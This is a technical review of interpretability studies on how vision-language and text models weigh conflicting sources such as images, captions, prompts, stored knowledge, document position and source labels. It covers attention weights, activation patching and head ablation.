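A model may attend to a fact without marking it as relevant to the answer. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compose and Fuse* with simple logical problems. A model receives a fact such as "Bob is curious" and a rule that curious people are purple, and must conclude that Bob is purple. The rules are always written, but the facts can appear as text, speech or a diagram. In the relevant experiment, one modality contained the fact needed for the answer and the other two contained irrelevant facts.

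Wang, Hou and colleagues averaged the attention that each head gave to each fact's tokens over the whole response. They then trained a simple classifier on these averages to distinguish useful facts from irrelevant ones. It was only moderately accurate for the three models they examined, but a classifier trained on the same kind of data identified a fact's modality perfectly. They conclude that the models' attention patterns do not encode which facts are useful.

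Averaging attention over the whole response may hide part of the signal. The models often list all the facts before they reason, so they may attend to useful and irrelevant facts alike. Attention to the useful fact might rise only when the model applies the rule, as attention to the image in Fruit-Math peaked at the fruit's name. The modality, by contrast, may be easy to identify simply because text, speech and diagrams have different numbers of tokens, which affects the average attention per token.

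The team also changed the attention weights by dividing the scores by a number called the temperature before the softmax. Temperatures above the normal value of 1 soften attention, spreading it more evenly. At a temperature of 1.8, the toy head's original weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 become 0.53, 0.30 and 0.17. In Qwen2.5-Omni, softening attention in the first four layers improved accuracy on the logical problems, while changing middle or late layers had little effect. Wang, Hou and colleagues take this as evidence that the early layers combine the modalities in a biased way.

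However, softening moves weight from tokens with high scores to tokens with low scores, regardless of their modality. The gain in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the modalities received more equal shares. The gain was also measured in only one model, on problems without conflicting facts.

In a separate test by Wang, Hou and colleagues, each modality supported a different answer. Qwen2.5-Omni followed the speech in 44.6 percent of cases, the text in 37.6 percent and the diagram in 17.2 percent. Softening attention in the early layers on these items would show whether it changes the model's preference or only its accuracy. Another model, Baichuan-Omni-1.5, followed the diagram most often, in 49.0 percent of cases, and the text in 33.7 percent. Yet when it was given a single fact with no conflict, it solved 79.4 percent of the problems with the fact in a diagram and 95.9 percent with the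 fact in text. A model therefore does not always prefer the modality it handles more accurately.

The team also improved all three models' accuracy without altering any weights, by asking the models to list all the facts first and reason about them in a second step. Since both softer early attention and a different prompt reduce Qwen2.5-Omni's errors on these problems, the success of softening does not establish that the early attention weights caused the errors.

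## Replacing and removing attention heads

Blocking or boosting attention to a whole source can change a model's answer, but it doesn't identify which parts of the model normally choose between sources. LLaVA-NeXT-7B has 1,024 attention heads, and most of them may have nothing to do with that choice. Researchers look for the relevant heads by replacing or removing the outputs of individual heads. This search doesn't use attention weights, so they can then check whether the weights of the selected heads change with the answer.

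### Activation patching on the blue strawberry

Lietzow and colleagues compared each model's run on the picture question, which asks what colour the blue strawberry is in the picture, with its run on the knowledge question, which asks what colour a strawberry usually is. They analysed only pictures for which the model answered both questions correctly (here, "blue" and "red"), which left between 73 and 212 pictures per model.

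Activation patching locates the differences inside the model between the two runs that affect the answer. The experimenter runs the model on both questions and stores its internal values, then runs it again on one question, replacing one component's value with the stored value from the other question. The model computes the rest as usual. If the answer moves towards the other run's answer, the component carries information that distinguishes the two runs.

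The replacement values must come from a second input. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) create this input by swapping the image for a matched one with a different meaning, instead of adding random noise to the original. Lietzow and colleagues keep the image and change only the question. They make all replacements at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

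They measure the result with a restoration score. Let $\Delta$ be the model's score for "red" minus its score for "blue". If the target is the run that the experimenter alters and the source is the run that supplies the new value, then

$$R=\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{source}}-\Delta_{\text{target}}}$$

A score of 0 means the replacement had no effect, and 1 means it closed the whole gap between the runs. Suppose $\Delta$ is 2 for the knowledge question and −4 for the picture question. Copying one head's output from the picture run into the knowledge run might lower $\Delta$ from 2 to −1. The restoration score is then −3 / −6 = 0.5, and the answer changes from "red" to "blue". Copying in the opposite direction might raise $\Delta$ from −4 to −1. This also gives a score of 0.5, but the answer remains "blue".

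Lietzow and colleagues first replaced the entire running vector at the last position, one layer at a time. Most of the restoration built up within 7 to 16 consecutive layers, starting 52 to 76 percent of the way through the model. In LLaVA-NeXT, which has 32 layers, vectors from the picture run changed half of the answers to the knowledge question by layer 12, but vectors from the knowledge run did not change half of the answers to the picture question until the last layer. Vectors from the picture run reached that point earlier in all five models, though only three layers earlier in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the picture's colour is available by default and that the model adds stored knowledge later.

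### A small group of heads

The same procedure gives every attention head two restoration scores, one for each direction of copying. Lietzow and colleagues found the line along which these pairs of scores vary most and selected the heads more than two standard deviations from the mean along it. The selected heads at one end are promoting heads, whose output moves the answer towards the run the output was copied from, and those at the other end are suppressing heads, whose output moves the answer away from that run. Together they make up 2.5 to 4.8 percent of all heads. These percentages partly reflect the selection rule, since 4.6 percent of any normal distribution lies more than two standard deviations from its mean.

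Removing the heads is better evidence that a small group matters, because it tests whether the answer depends on them, while patching shows that a head's output can change the answer. The table shows the results of setting the outputs of all promoting heads to zero at the last position. Its last column gives the average drop in image share (the selected heads' total weight on image tokens) from the picture question to the knowledge question.

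| Model | Promoting heads | Knowledge-based answers overturned (%) | Picture-based answers overturned (%) | Drop in image share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9 of 576 | 84.9 | 1.4 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21 of 784 | 68.4 | 2.4 | 0.19 to 0.24 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 24 of 1,024 | 75.0 | 7.5 | 0.19 to 0.24 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 8 of 208 | 95.9 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| PaliGemma-10B | 12 of 672 | 88.7 | 1.7 | near 0 |

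Removing the suppressing heads overturned between 0.5 and 19.2 percent of the knowledge-based answers. That comparison is useful, but every model has fewer suppressing heads than promoting heads, and the study did not remove an equal number of random heads as a control.

The effect of removing a single head varies between models. In PaliGemma-3B, removing one head overturned 58.7 percent of the knowledge-based answers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing the strongest head overturned only 9.4 percent. Of the answers that changed when the whole group was removed, 85.5 percent stayed the same no matter which single head was removed. Someone who tested this model's heads one at a time might therefore conclude that none of them mattered much.

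The heads are not specific to colour. Lietzow and colleagues repeated the search on pictures of implausible scenes, such as a snowman in a desert, with 17 to 33 usable pictures per model. The second search recovered at least 83 percent of the promoting heads in every model. Removing the heads it found overturned 38 to 59 percent of knowledge-based answers and 4 to 14 percent of picture-based ones. The difference was statistically significant in every model except LLaVA-NeXT.

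### Attention routing and representation routing

The Qwen and LLaVA heads shift their attention from image to text, which Lietzow and colleagues call attention routing. PaliGemma's heads hardly shift their attention but are just as necessary, so they must receive different information from the tokens they attend to, which the team calls representation routing. Measuring only the share of attention these heads give to the image would therefore reveal the switch in Qwen and LLaVA but not in PaliGemma.

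The equation for a head's output allows both kinds of switch. If a token has the weight $\alpha$ and the value $v$ in one run, and $\alpha'$ and $v'$ in the other, its contribution changes by

$$\alpha'v'-\alpha v=(\alpha'-\alpha)\,\frac{v+v'}{2}+\frac{\alpha+\alpha'}{2}\,(v'-v)$$

The first term on the right side is the part due to the weights, and the second is the part due to the values. Suppose an image token's value favours "blue" by 2 and its weight is 0.8, so it contributes 1.6. The contribution falls to 1.2 if either the weight alone falls to 0.6 or the value alone falls to 1.5. The rest of the model receives the same number in both cases, but the attention weights change only in the first. Calculating both terms for each selected head would show how much of the switch the weights account for, including in Qwen and LLaVA, where the values of the text tokens may also change.

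PaliGemma's heads may be able to work this way because its image and prompt tokens can attend to one another in both directions. The image tokens can therefore take in information from the question and change their values before the selected heads attend to them. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, image tokens that come before the question cannot attend to it, so a head can take more or less from them only by changing its attention weights. Lietzow and colleagues do not test this explanation, but one could do so by blocking the image tokens' attention to the question in PaliGemma and checking whether the model can still switch.

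Even when attention shifts, the shift doesn't identify the heads that the answer depends on. In each model family, attention shifts in the same pattern in suppressing heads as in promoting heads. But in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing the 21 promoting heads overturned 68.4 percent of the knowledge-based answers, while removing the eight suppressing heads overturned only 0.5 percent. The difference in group size may account for some of this gap, but a large change in a head's image share is not enough to show that the head is necessary.

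The shift may also follow the question rather than the answer, since the team analysed only pictures for which both answers were correct. LLaVA-NeXT named the usual colour of a recoloured object in only 21.7 percent of cases. If its heads also moved their attention to the text in the remaining cases, one could tell from the weights what the user asked, but not which source the model followed. The excluded examples could settle this, because many have the same question but a different answer.

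### What the two questions leave open

The search compares two differently worded questions, so it may find heads that carry the instruction "usually" to the last position. Without them, the model might name the picture's colour only because it no longer has the instruction to ignore the picture. Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest pairing each question with both the original and the recoloured picture. If a head helps resolve the conflict, its effect when picture and knowledge disagree should be larger than the sum of the separate effects of the question and the picture.

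As a partial check, they kept the question fixed and switched the picture between the original and the recoloured version. Removing the promoting heads found this way overturned 1.8 to 40.6 percent of picture-based answers, which they note is still well below the 68 to 96 percent of knowledge-based answers overturned in the main experiment. But in the Qwen and LLaVA models, removing these heads overturned a larger share of picture-based answers than of knowledge-based ones (40.6 versus 1.4 percent in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and 32.1 versus 3.8 percent in LLaVA-NeXT). The method used to find the heads therefore partly determines which kind of answer appears to depend on a few of them.

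Counting changed answers can also exaggerate the asymmetry. In the worked example, two replacements had the same restoration score, but only one changed the answer, because "red" had a smaller lead in one run than "blue" had in the other. The models often failed to name the usual colour, so many of their correct answers to the knowledge question may have had a narrow lead. But this can't explain the whole asymmetry, because the restoration scores also rose earlier in one direction than in the other, and they adjust for the gap between the runs.

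All of these interventions take place at the last position. The analysis therefore leaves out heads that act earlier, for example while the model processes the image tokens, and Lietzow and colleagues note that it may underestimate the role of those heads. This is a serious gap for models such as LLaVA-1.5, where most image information reaches the last token through the words of the question. The experiments also cover only models with 3 to 10 billion parameters.

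### Heads that write the answer

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, found a closer link between attention and a head's role. They showed LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma 3 12B pictures of implausible scenes, each with an unfinished sentence. For example, both models continue "The wolf is howling at the" with "moon" when given only the text, but tend to continue it with "sun" when also shown a picture of a wolf howling at the sun. For each head, they calculated which of the two words its output at the last position directly favours. They then selected the 20 heads that most consistently favoured the word matching the picture and the 20 that most consistently favoured the text-only word.

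In LLaVA-NeXT, the heads that favoured the picture's word gave the image 61 percent of their attention, compared with 29 percent for the heads that favoured the usual word from stored knowledge. In Gemma 3 the figures were 52 and 25 percent. The average over all heads was 22 percent in both models, so even the heads that favoured the usual word attended to the image more than average, and their image attention was low only in comparison with the opposing group.

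The selection method probably explains much of the difference from PaliGemma. A late head that writes "sun" can get that information most directly from the image tokens. Lietzow and colleagues selected heads by their total effect, which can pass through later layers. When they translated the change in each head's output into words, a few late heads had the picture's colour among the top 20 words in more than 80 percent of examples, while most of the others almost never did. They call the latter routing heads because these heads change the answer without writing it.

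Ortu and colleagues also changed the attention weights directly. At the last position, they multiplied the image weights by $1-\lambda$ in the heads that favoured the picture's word and the text weights by $1+\lambda$ in the heads that favoured the usual word. In the unaltered LLaVA-NeXT, the usual word beat the picture's word in 27 percent of cases. Positive values of $\lambda$ raised this share to as much as 74 percent, and negative values lowered it to 16 percent. In Gemma 3 the share reached 83 percent. The same change in 100 random heads had no substantial effect. Reducing the selected heads' attention to the image left accuracy unchanged on POPE, a test of whether a model recognises which objects are present, so these heads do not seem to be necessary for visual recognition in general.

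This is the most direct evidence that the attention weights of particular heads can determine whether a model follows an image or its stored knowledge. But some of the changes were far outside the range of ordinary attention. In a test of how many heads to alter, $\lambda$ was 3, which multiplies the image weights by −2 and the text weights by 4. A negative weight makes a head subtract the image's contribution, which softmax attention never does. So here too, being able to change the preference does not show that the original weights caused it.

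The selected heads' attention also helped locate evidence within the image. Removing the 10 to 30 percent of patches that the picture-favouring heads attended to most made the usual word win markedly more often, while removing random patches had little effect. Attention weights can therefore indicate where the evidence lies, once another method has identified the heads to examine.

### Router and promotion heads

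A single head can also have a large effect when a picture conflicts with a caption rather than with stored knowledge. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a picture and a false caption and asked it to report the content of one of them. By multiplying head outputs at the last position, the paper found two types of influential head. Router heads promote the source the question asks about, while promotion heads favour one modality regardless of the question. The table shows accuracy on a set of everyday photographs after multiplying the output of one head by 10.

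| Head | Correct about the image (%) | Correct about the caption (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 86.0 |
| Router head | 95.2 | 92.3 |
| Image promotion head | 96.3 | 55.0 |
| Caption promotion head | 73.5 | 96.3 |

The multiplication happens after the head computes its attention weights, so it does not change them. The image promotion head's attention at that position would be the same in the model that reports captions correctly 86 percent of the time and the one that does so 55 percent of the time.

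Amplifying a single head did not remove a strong preference. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images, the model followed the caption so often that it identified the image correctly in only 34.5 percent of cases. Amplifying the router head raised this to 44.5 percent, and amplifying the image promotion head raised it to 47.5 percent. The classification of heads is approximate, since many had noisy or irregular effects as the multiplier changed. The head experiments also cover only one model.

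Although these effects were small, the running vectors in the last layer strongly predicted accuracy. The study sorted these vectors into clusters and measured how closely the clusters matched the content of the images and of the captions. Across models, datasets and questions, the difference between the two matches correlated at 0.94 with accuracy on the requested source. This measure does not use attention weights, but because it is taken in the last layer, it may describe a choice the model has already made.

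### Heads that drive or resist a false premise

A user's question can itself contain the false claim, for example by asking about an object that is not in the picture. In *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that make a model accept such a claim. They tested five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on MMMC, a benchmark that pairs each misleading question with a neutral question about the same image.

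They call their method path patching. In its strict form, path patching sends a change along one chosen route through the model and holds the other routes fixed. The formula that Jiang and colleagues give replaces a head's output with its value from the neutral question and names no particular route, so it works like activation patching. They measure the model's leaning towards the false answer by

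$$L=\log p(\text{false answer})-\log p(\text{true answer})$$

The importance of a head is $L$ in the misleading run minus $L$ after the replacement, averaged over 256 examples. If $L$ falls from 1.2 to 0.9, the importance is 0.3, and the head is called a driving head because its original output favoured the false answer. If $L$ rises, the importance is negative and the head is called a resisting head.

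In all five models, the driving heads had more total importance than the resisting heads, by a factor of 1.51 on average. Jiang and colleagues see this imbalance as one reason why the models follow the false premise instead of the image. But some imbalance would appear in any model that a false premise misleads, so a ratio above 1 is largely another measure of the behaviour it is meant to explain. If the effects of individual heads added up, their sum would be the difference in $L$ between the misleading and the neutral question. That difference is positive whenever the premise makes the false answer more likely, so the driving heads would have to outweigh the resisting ones.

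The distribution of importance is more informative, because it doesn't follow from this arithmetic. On average, the five strongest resisting heads accounted for 27.2 percent of all resisting importance, and the five strongest driving heads for 14.0 percent of all driving importance. Resistance to a false premise therefore seems to depend on fewer heads.

Ablation on 500 other examples confirmed the direction of both effects. The models accepted false premises less often without driving heads and more often without resisting heads, while removing equal numbers of random heads left the rate close to the original. On the full test of object questions, removing driving heads lowered the rate from 69.0 to 42.9 percent in InternVL3-8B and from 28.8 to 22.5 percent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It also reduced errors about attributes and relations, although the team had used only object questions to find the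 heads. LLaVA-7B still accepted 66.1 percent of false premises without its driving heads, down from 86.4 percent, so the selected heads explain only part of its preference for text.

### Selecting heads by their attention

Patching every head takes many runs, so selecting heads by their attention would be more convenient. Jiang and colleagues compared the two approaches. Their method, MACI, uses the outputs of resisting heads to detect a conflict and removes the driving heads only when it finds one. An existing method, ASCD, selects heads by attention statistics. The table shows, in percent, the share of false premises each model accepted and its accuracy on neutral questions.

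| Model | False premises accepted, unaltered | With MACI | With ASCD | Accuracy, unaltered | With MACI | With ASCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8 | 24.1 | 29.1 | 78.2 | 77.7 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5 | 26.4 | 33.8 | 74.7 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0 | 46.8 | 50.8 | 73.5 | 68.8 | 58.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4 | 26.2 | 46.5 | 71.9 | 70.0 | 59.1 |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4 | 67.6 | 88.7 | 63.4 | 56.9 | 56.8 |

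ASCD reduced errors in only one of the five models and lowered accuracy on neutral questions by more than 6 points in four of them. Jiang and colleagues suggest that attention statistics do not distinguish the heads that cause these errors from heads needed for general purposes.

MACI has an advantage in this comparison because the team selected its heads and trained its conflict detector on other examples from MMMC. On a separate benchmark, MACI still lowered acceptance of false premises by an average of 7.9 points, compared with 1.1 for ASCD. The methods also intervene in different ways, so the results do not isolate the effect of head selection. A direct test would remove the same number of heads in the same way, choosing them by attention in one case and by patching in the other.

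Weight and effect also differ in Block Attention Residuals, a newer design that also assigns weights to layers. Each step takes a softmax-weighted average of earlier states instead of a plain running sum, and the weight a state receives is called its routing mass. In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, Javadov (2026) removed groups of these states from a model with 0.6 billion parameters and rescaled the remaining weights. In the steps that feed the MLPs, the current state had a mass of 0.60, and removing it lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.25. The initial embeddings had a mass of 0.23, but removing them lowered it by 6.38. The most recently completed group of layers had a mass of about 0.09, and removing it had no detectable effect. Javadov tested one trained model on an artificial retrieval task, so the numbers may not carry over to larger models, and the task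 did not involve competing sources.

### Replacing the feed-forward layers

A preference may also depend on the MLPs, which have no attention weights. *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* tested this with CLEVR-CONFLICT, a dataset of images paired with statements that contradict them. LLaVA-1.6 followed the image 9.2 percent of the time and Qwen2.5-VL 80.7 percent. Replacing MLP outputs in the layers where each model settles on an answer changed 73.3 percent of Qwen's text-following answers and 23.4 percent of LLaVA's. The study attributes the gap to architecture, with the mechanism concentrated in a few places in one model and spread out in the other.

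These percentages refer to very different groups of answers. If every answer that did not follow the image followed the text, the replacement changed about 14 percent of all of Qwen's answers and 21 percent of all of LLaVA's. Qwen followed the text in at most a fifth of cases, and these may have been close decisions that a moderate disturbance could reverse. Comparing the models on examples where both favor the text by a similar margin would show whether one model's mechanism is more concentrated than the other's.

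The study also reports that the MLPs are necessary but not sufficient for following the text. They reinforce the language model's expectations only when a conflicting statement has activated them. Attention has to bring information from the statement to the position where the MLP acts, so measuring either alone could miss part of what determines the preference.

In other experiments, MLPs mattered less, at least for conflicts with stored knowledge. Ortu and colleagues changed the last three MLPs and found only marginal effects. Lietzow and colleagues found that removing the promoting MLPs overturned 74.0 percent of knowledge-based answers in Qwen2.5-VL-3B but 28.8 percent in the 7B model. They found no promoting MLPs in LLaVA-NeXT or PaliGemma. The studies tested different types of conflict and altered different layers in different ways, so they do not yet show how the role of MLPs varies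 between models.

The number of layers a model needs to interpret an image may affect which source prevails. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) tested models on texts that contradicted their stored knowledge about a subject, identified by either a picture or a written name. The models answered from stored knowledge more often when the subject was identified by a picture. The study then copied the image tokens' vectors from a later layer back into the first layer, so that the model began with a partly interpreted image. The models then followed the text more often, and relied on stored knowledge almost as little as they did with a written name. The paper proposes that image tokens resemble the corresponding words only after several layers, too late for the text to suppress the stored answer in the early MLPs. However, the copying also gives the image additional layers of processing, and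 the model recomputes its attention weights from the new vectors, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of earlier interpretation.

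## Preferences among text sources and stored knowledge

When all the input is text, comparing sources does not depend on an image encoder or the number of image tokens. But one of the sources may be stored knowledge, which has no tokens and so receives no attention weight. For example, given the prompt "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?", a model that answers "Paris" rather than "Rome" is following its stored knowledge over the prompt.

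### Stored knowledge behind the words of the prompt

Stored knowledge can show in the attention weights only indirectly. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, studied prompts of this form in two older language models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using only capitals that the model knew. They zeroed the last token's attention to chosen words in windows of nine layers. When GPT-2 XL answered from stored knowledge ("Paris"), blocking its attention to "Rome" in the middle to late layers made that answer more likely, while blocking its attention to "France" in the same false sentence made it less likely. Their explanation is that early MLPs add facts about the country to the running vector at "France", and later heads extract "Paris" from it.

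A false sentence can therefore help the model reach the true answer. If a head gives 0.3 of its attention to "France" and 0.3 to "Rome", the sentence receives 0.6 in total. Moving 0.2 from "Rome" to "France" would favour "Paris" but leave that total unchanged. Adding up attention by source would not show the change, but measuring it for each word would.

Jin and colleagues also tested prompts with both a true and a false sentence about the capital. GPT-2 XL gave the answer that matched its stored knowledge 97.6 percent of the time, and it now seemed to copy "Paris" from the true sentence instead of extracting it from "France". Attention weights might show which sentence the model selected but not why, since the two sentences differ only in the city named and in their order. If the true sentence always came first, as it does in the prompt printed in the paper, position may also have contributed.

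### Memory heads and context heads

To find out which heads determine the answer when the prompt conflicts with stored knowledge, Jin and colleagues measured each head's effect using the strict form of path patching. They replaced the head's output with its output from a run that had a placeholder instead of the false capital, then measured how much the lead of "Rome" over "Paris" changed. They used a similar procedure to measure each head's importance for "Paris". Memory heads favour the stored answer, and context heads favour the prompt's answer. Both types are mainly in the middle and late layers.

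Jin and colleagues then removed heads that worked against the answer they wanted, and used separate development data to decide how many to remove. The table shows, for three models, the percentage of questions about capitals that received each answer.

| Model | Stored answer, unaltered | Stored answer, context heads removed | Prompt's answer, unaltered | Prompt's answer, memory heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
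| GPT-2 XL | 59.2 | 97.9 | 40.8 | 68.9 |
| GPT-J | 37.5 | 93.3 | 62.5 | 99.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 46.3 | 98.1 | 53.7 | 97.4 |

The heads also influenced answers about other kinds of facts, but less reliably. On questions about official languages, removing LLaMA2-7B's context heads raised the share of answers drawn from stored knowledge from 18.8 to 73.7 percent. On questions about countries, the same procedure raised GPT-2 XL's share only from 37.2 to 50.9 percent.

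Like other head removals, these results show that the selected heads can control the preference, but not that their attention weights do.

The division into two types is also less stable than the names suggest. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) compared a one-sentence false statement with a coherent paragraph of evidence for the same claim. They removed single attention heads from Gemma, a small Google language model, and measured how the probability of each answer changed.

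| Removed head | Prompt's answer, one sentence | Prompt's answer, paragraph | Stored answer, one sentence | Stored answer, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

With one sentence, removing any of the four heads makes the prompt's answer more likely, so all four are memory heads by Jin and colleagues' definition. With a paragraph, removing either of the last two makes that answer less likely, so those two become context heads. Li and colleagues swap the two labels, but under their labels the last two heads still change type.

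The effects of removing several heads are also not additive. With the paragraph, the stored answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the most helpful head raised this to 0.12 and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues suggest that a head's function depends on what earlier layers have written into the running vectors, so changing early heads can change what later ones do.

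Their tests on whole layers are weaker evidence. Removing almost any layer's attention or MLP lowered the stored answer's probability when nothing contradicted that answer, and raised it when a paragraph contradicted it. But the probability started close to 1 in the first case, with little room to rise, and at 0.03 in the second, with little room to fall, so general damage to the model could produce much of this pattern.

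Some heads do have a consistent effect across types of prompt. Li and colleagues' method selects only heads that never work against the desired answer in any type of prompt, then adds scaled copies of their outputs in a second run. The method could almost completely reverse the tendency to follow a misleading paragraph. Labeling a head therefore requires testing it on several types of prompt. It is still unclear why some heads switch, since removing a head's output cannot show whether its attention weights or its values changed.

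The models' answers are just as sensitive to the prompt. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models on similar conflicts and found that wording alone changed the share of answers drawn from stored knowledge by up to 95 percentage points. The largest change was in Qwen3-14B, between a direct question and a sentence to complete that began with "Of course". Without a conflicting prompt, GPT-2 models and Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters could name none of the book authors in the test, so repeating a false author from the prompt did not show that they preferred the prompt to stored knowledge.

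Inserting 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of cases in which Pythia-2.8B followed the statement from 29 to 93 percent. If the extra text had simply diluted attention to the statement and so weakened its influence, the share should have fallen. It did fall in many other models, by up to 28.2 percentage points in the Qwen3 family and 38.8 in Mistral's Ministral-3 family. Fouilhé and colleagues measured answers and the predictions available at each layer, but not attention, so it is unknown whether attention to the statement changed in the same direction.

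### Position in the prompt

In a prompt with many documents, a document's position also affects how much attention it gets. In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) gave the language model Vicuna-7B a question with 20 retrieved documents, only one of which contained the answer. Models tend to do worse when this document is in the middle (the "lost in the middle" effect). The team measured attention per token for each document, averaged over all layers and heads. Documents near the beginning and end got more attention than those in the middle, and this U-shaped pattern remained when the team shuffled the documents.

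Content mattered too. In the tenth position, the document with the answer received more attention than the documents that landed there after shuffling. Hsieh and colleagues therefore treat attention to document $x$ in position $k$ as the sum of a relevance term, a position term and noise:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(x,k)=\mathrm{rel}(x)+\mathrm{bias}(k)+\varepsilon$$

If relevance and position add together to determine attention, moving two documents from one position to another should leave the difference between their attention values about the same. These differences had a rank correlation of 0.76 across positions. A version that multiplies relevance and position, which is closer to how softmax works, did about as well, with a correlation of 0.75.

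To remove the position term, the team puts a dummy document with fixed content in each position and subtracts its attention:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(x,k)-\mathrm{Attn}(x_{\text{dummy}},k)\approx\mathrm{rel}(x)-\mathrm{rel}(x_{\text{dummy}})$$

Suppose the first document receives 0.050 of the attention and the tenth receives 0.020, while the dummy receives 0.048 in the first position and 0.010 in the tenth. Subtracting the dummy's values leaves 0.002 for the first document and 0.010 for the tenth, so the tenth now ranks higher.

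Hsieh and colleagues put the relevant document in the middle, ranked the documents by raw attention and by calibrated attention, and counted how often the relevant one was in the top three. With 20 documents, it was in the top three 20.5 percent of the time by raw attention and 68.3 percent by calibrated attention. With ten documents, the figures were 36.4 and 74.3 percent. A random ranking would achieve 15 percent with 20 documents and 30 percent with ten, so averaged raw attention barely helped to find a relevant document in the middle, although the weights contained the information.

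The team also changed the weights during the run. If $a_{k,i}$ is the weight on token $i$ of document $k$, the new weight is

$$a'_{k,i}=C\,\frac{\alpha_k}{\mathrm{Attn}(x_k,k)}\,a_{k,i}$$

where $\alpha_k$ comes from a softmax over the calibrated values and $C$ keeps the documents' total attention the same. When the relevant document was in the middle, accuracy rose by 6 to 15 percentage points. Across two models, two datasets and different positions, calibration improved accuracy in 22 of 24 cases.

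This is stronger evidence than the U-shape alone that the distribution of attention affects answers. Because the documents' total attention does not change, the method also avoids leaving too little for the question or instruction, which can happen when one source is boosted. However, besides removing the effect of position, the method uses a softmax that can concentrate attention on the document that seems most relevant, which might help even in a model without position bias. Giving every document the same attention would show how much of the gain comes from removing the bias alone.

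The experiment also does not directly test preference, since only one document could answer the question. On questions that Vicuna got wrong, the document most similar to its response was among the ten most attended in 74 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent by chance. But the first document's position may have led the model both to use it and to attend to it. Showing the model two contradictory documents in both orders would be a cleaner test. Hsieh and colleagues leave the cause of the position bias open.

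### Attributing an answer to documents

Calibration corrects the average attention over heads for the effect of position. Another approach is to learn which heads to include in the average. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines a source's influence as how much less likely the original answer becomes when the source is removed. Measuring this directly requires running the model many times for each answer, so the method uses attention weights to predict it.

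Their method, AT2, gives source $s$ the score

$$\tau(s)=\sum_h\theta_h A_h(s)$$

where $A_h(s)$ is the total attention that head $h$ gives to the source, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and $\theta_h$ is a learned coefficient. The sum covers all heads in all layers. To learn the coefficients, they take an answer the model has already given, block each source with a probability of one half, and record the new probability of that answer. They repeat this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples. Training then adjusts the coefficients until the summed scores of the unblocked sources correlate as closely as possible with the answer's log-odds. This takes about 64,000 runs, but a new answer then needs no further blocking.

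When models summarized documents or answered questions about them, AT2 predicted the effects of removing text about as well as methods that needed many model runs for each answer. Averaging the attention weights over all heads did worse, and was quite inaccurate for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini was given a report of an American football game and stated the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. AT2 highlighted words related to the answer, while the average gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary word.

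Averaging attention across heads can hide useful weights. Suppose one head gives document A 0.7 of its attention and document B 0.1, while another gives A 0.1 and B 0.8. If only the first head's attention correlates with the effect of removing a document, weighting the heads by 1 and 0 ranks A ahead, by 0.7 to 0.1, but a plain average ranks B ahead, by 0.45 to 0.40. Averages can therefore perform poorly even when attention weights contain information about influence, but using that information requires finding the heads that provide it.

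In AT2 this knowledge comes from the blocking experiments, and the weights only help to apply it to new answers. The success of the learned scores supports the claim that attention can predict influence, but it does not show that the heads with large coefficients produce the answer. A head could get a large coefficient by reliably attending to the document that other heads use, even if it adds nothing to the answer itself. Removing the heads with the largest coefficients would test whether they contribute to the answer.

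Conflicts between sources pose two further problems for AT2. It gives each head one coefficient for all prompts, but Li and colleagues found heads whose effect reverses with the type of prompt. A head may also attend to two contradictory documents at once. If its coefficient is positive, it raises the scores of both, even though removing one would make the answer more likely. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not test AT2 on datasets built around contradictions.

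Documents could receive the same scores whether the model's answer depends on them completely or comes from stored knowledge and would hardly change without them. This is because the training objective is a correlation within each example, which rewards correct relative effects regardless of their overall size. A single run without any documents would distinguish the two cases.

### Named outlets, types of source and repetition

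Models can also favour a document because of its stated source. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) tested this in 12 models in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, using pairs of texts with the same content but different source labels. For example, models chose which of two equivalent news stories met higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently favoured certain outlets. These preferences depended on the subject. Models chose papers labelled as coming from the New England Journal of Medicine 96 percent of the time when the topic was medicine, but 19 percent when it was computer vision.

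The form of a source label can affect a model's preference as much as its meaning does. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80 percent of comparisons when it was labeled by name, but in only 53 percent when it was labeled by its handle on the social network X. Instructions to disregard the source had little effect.

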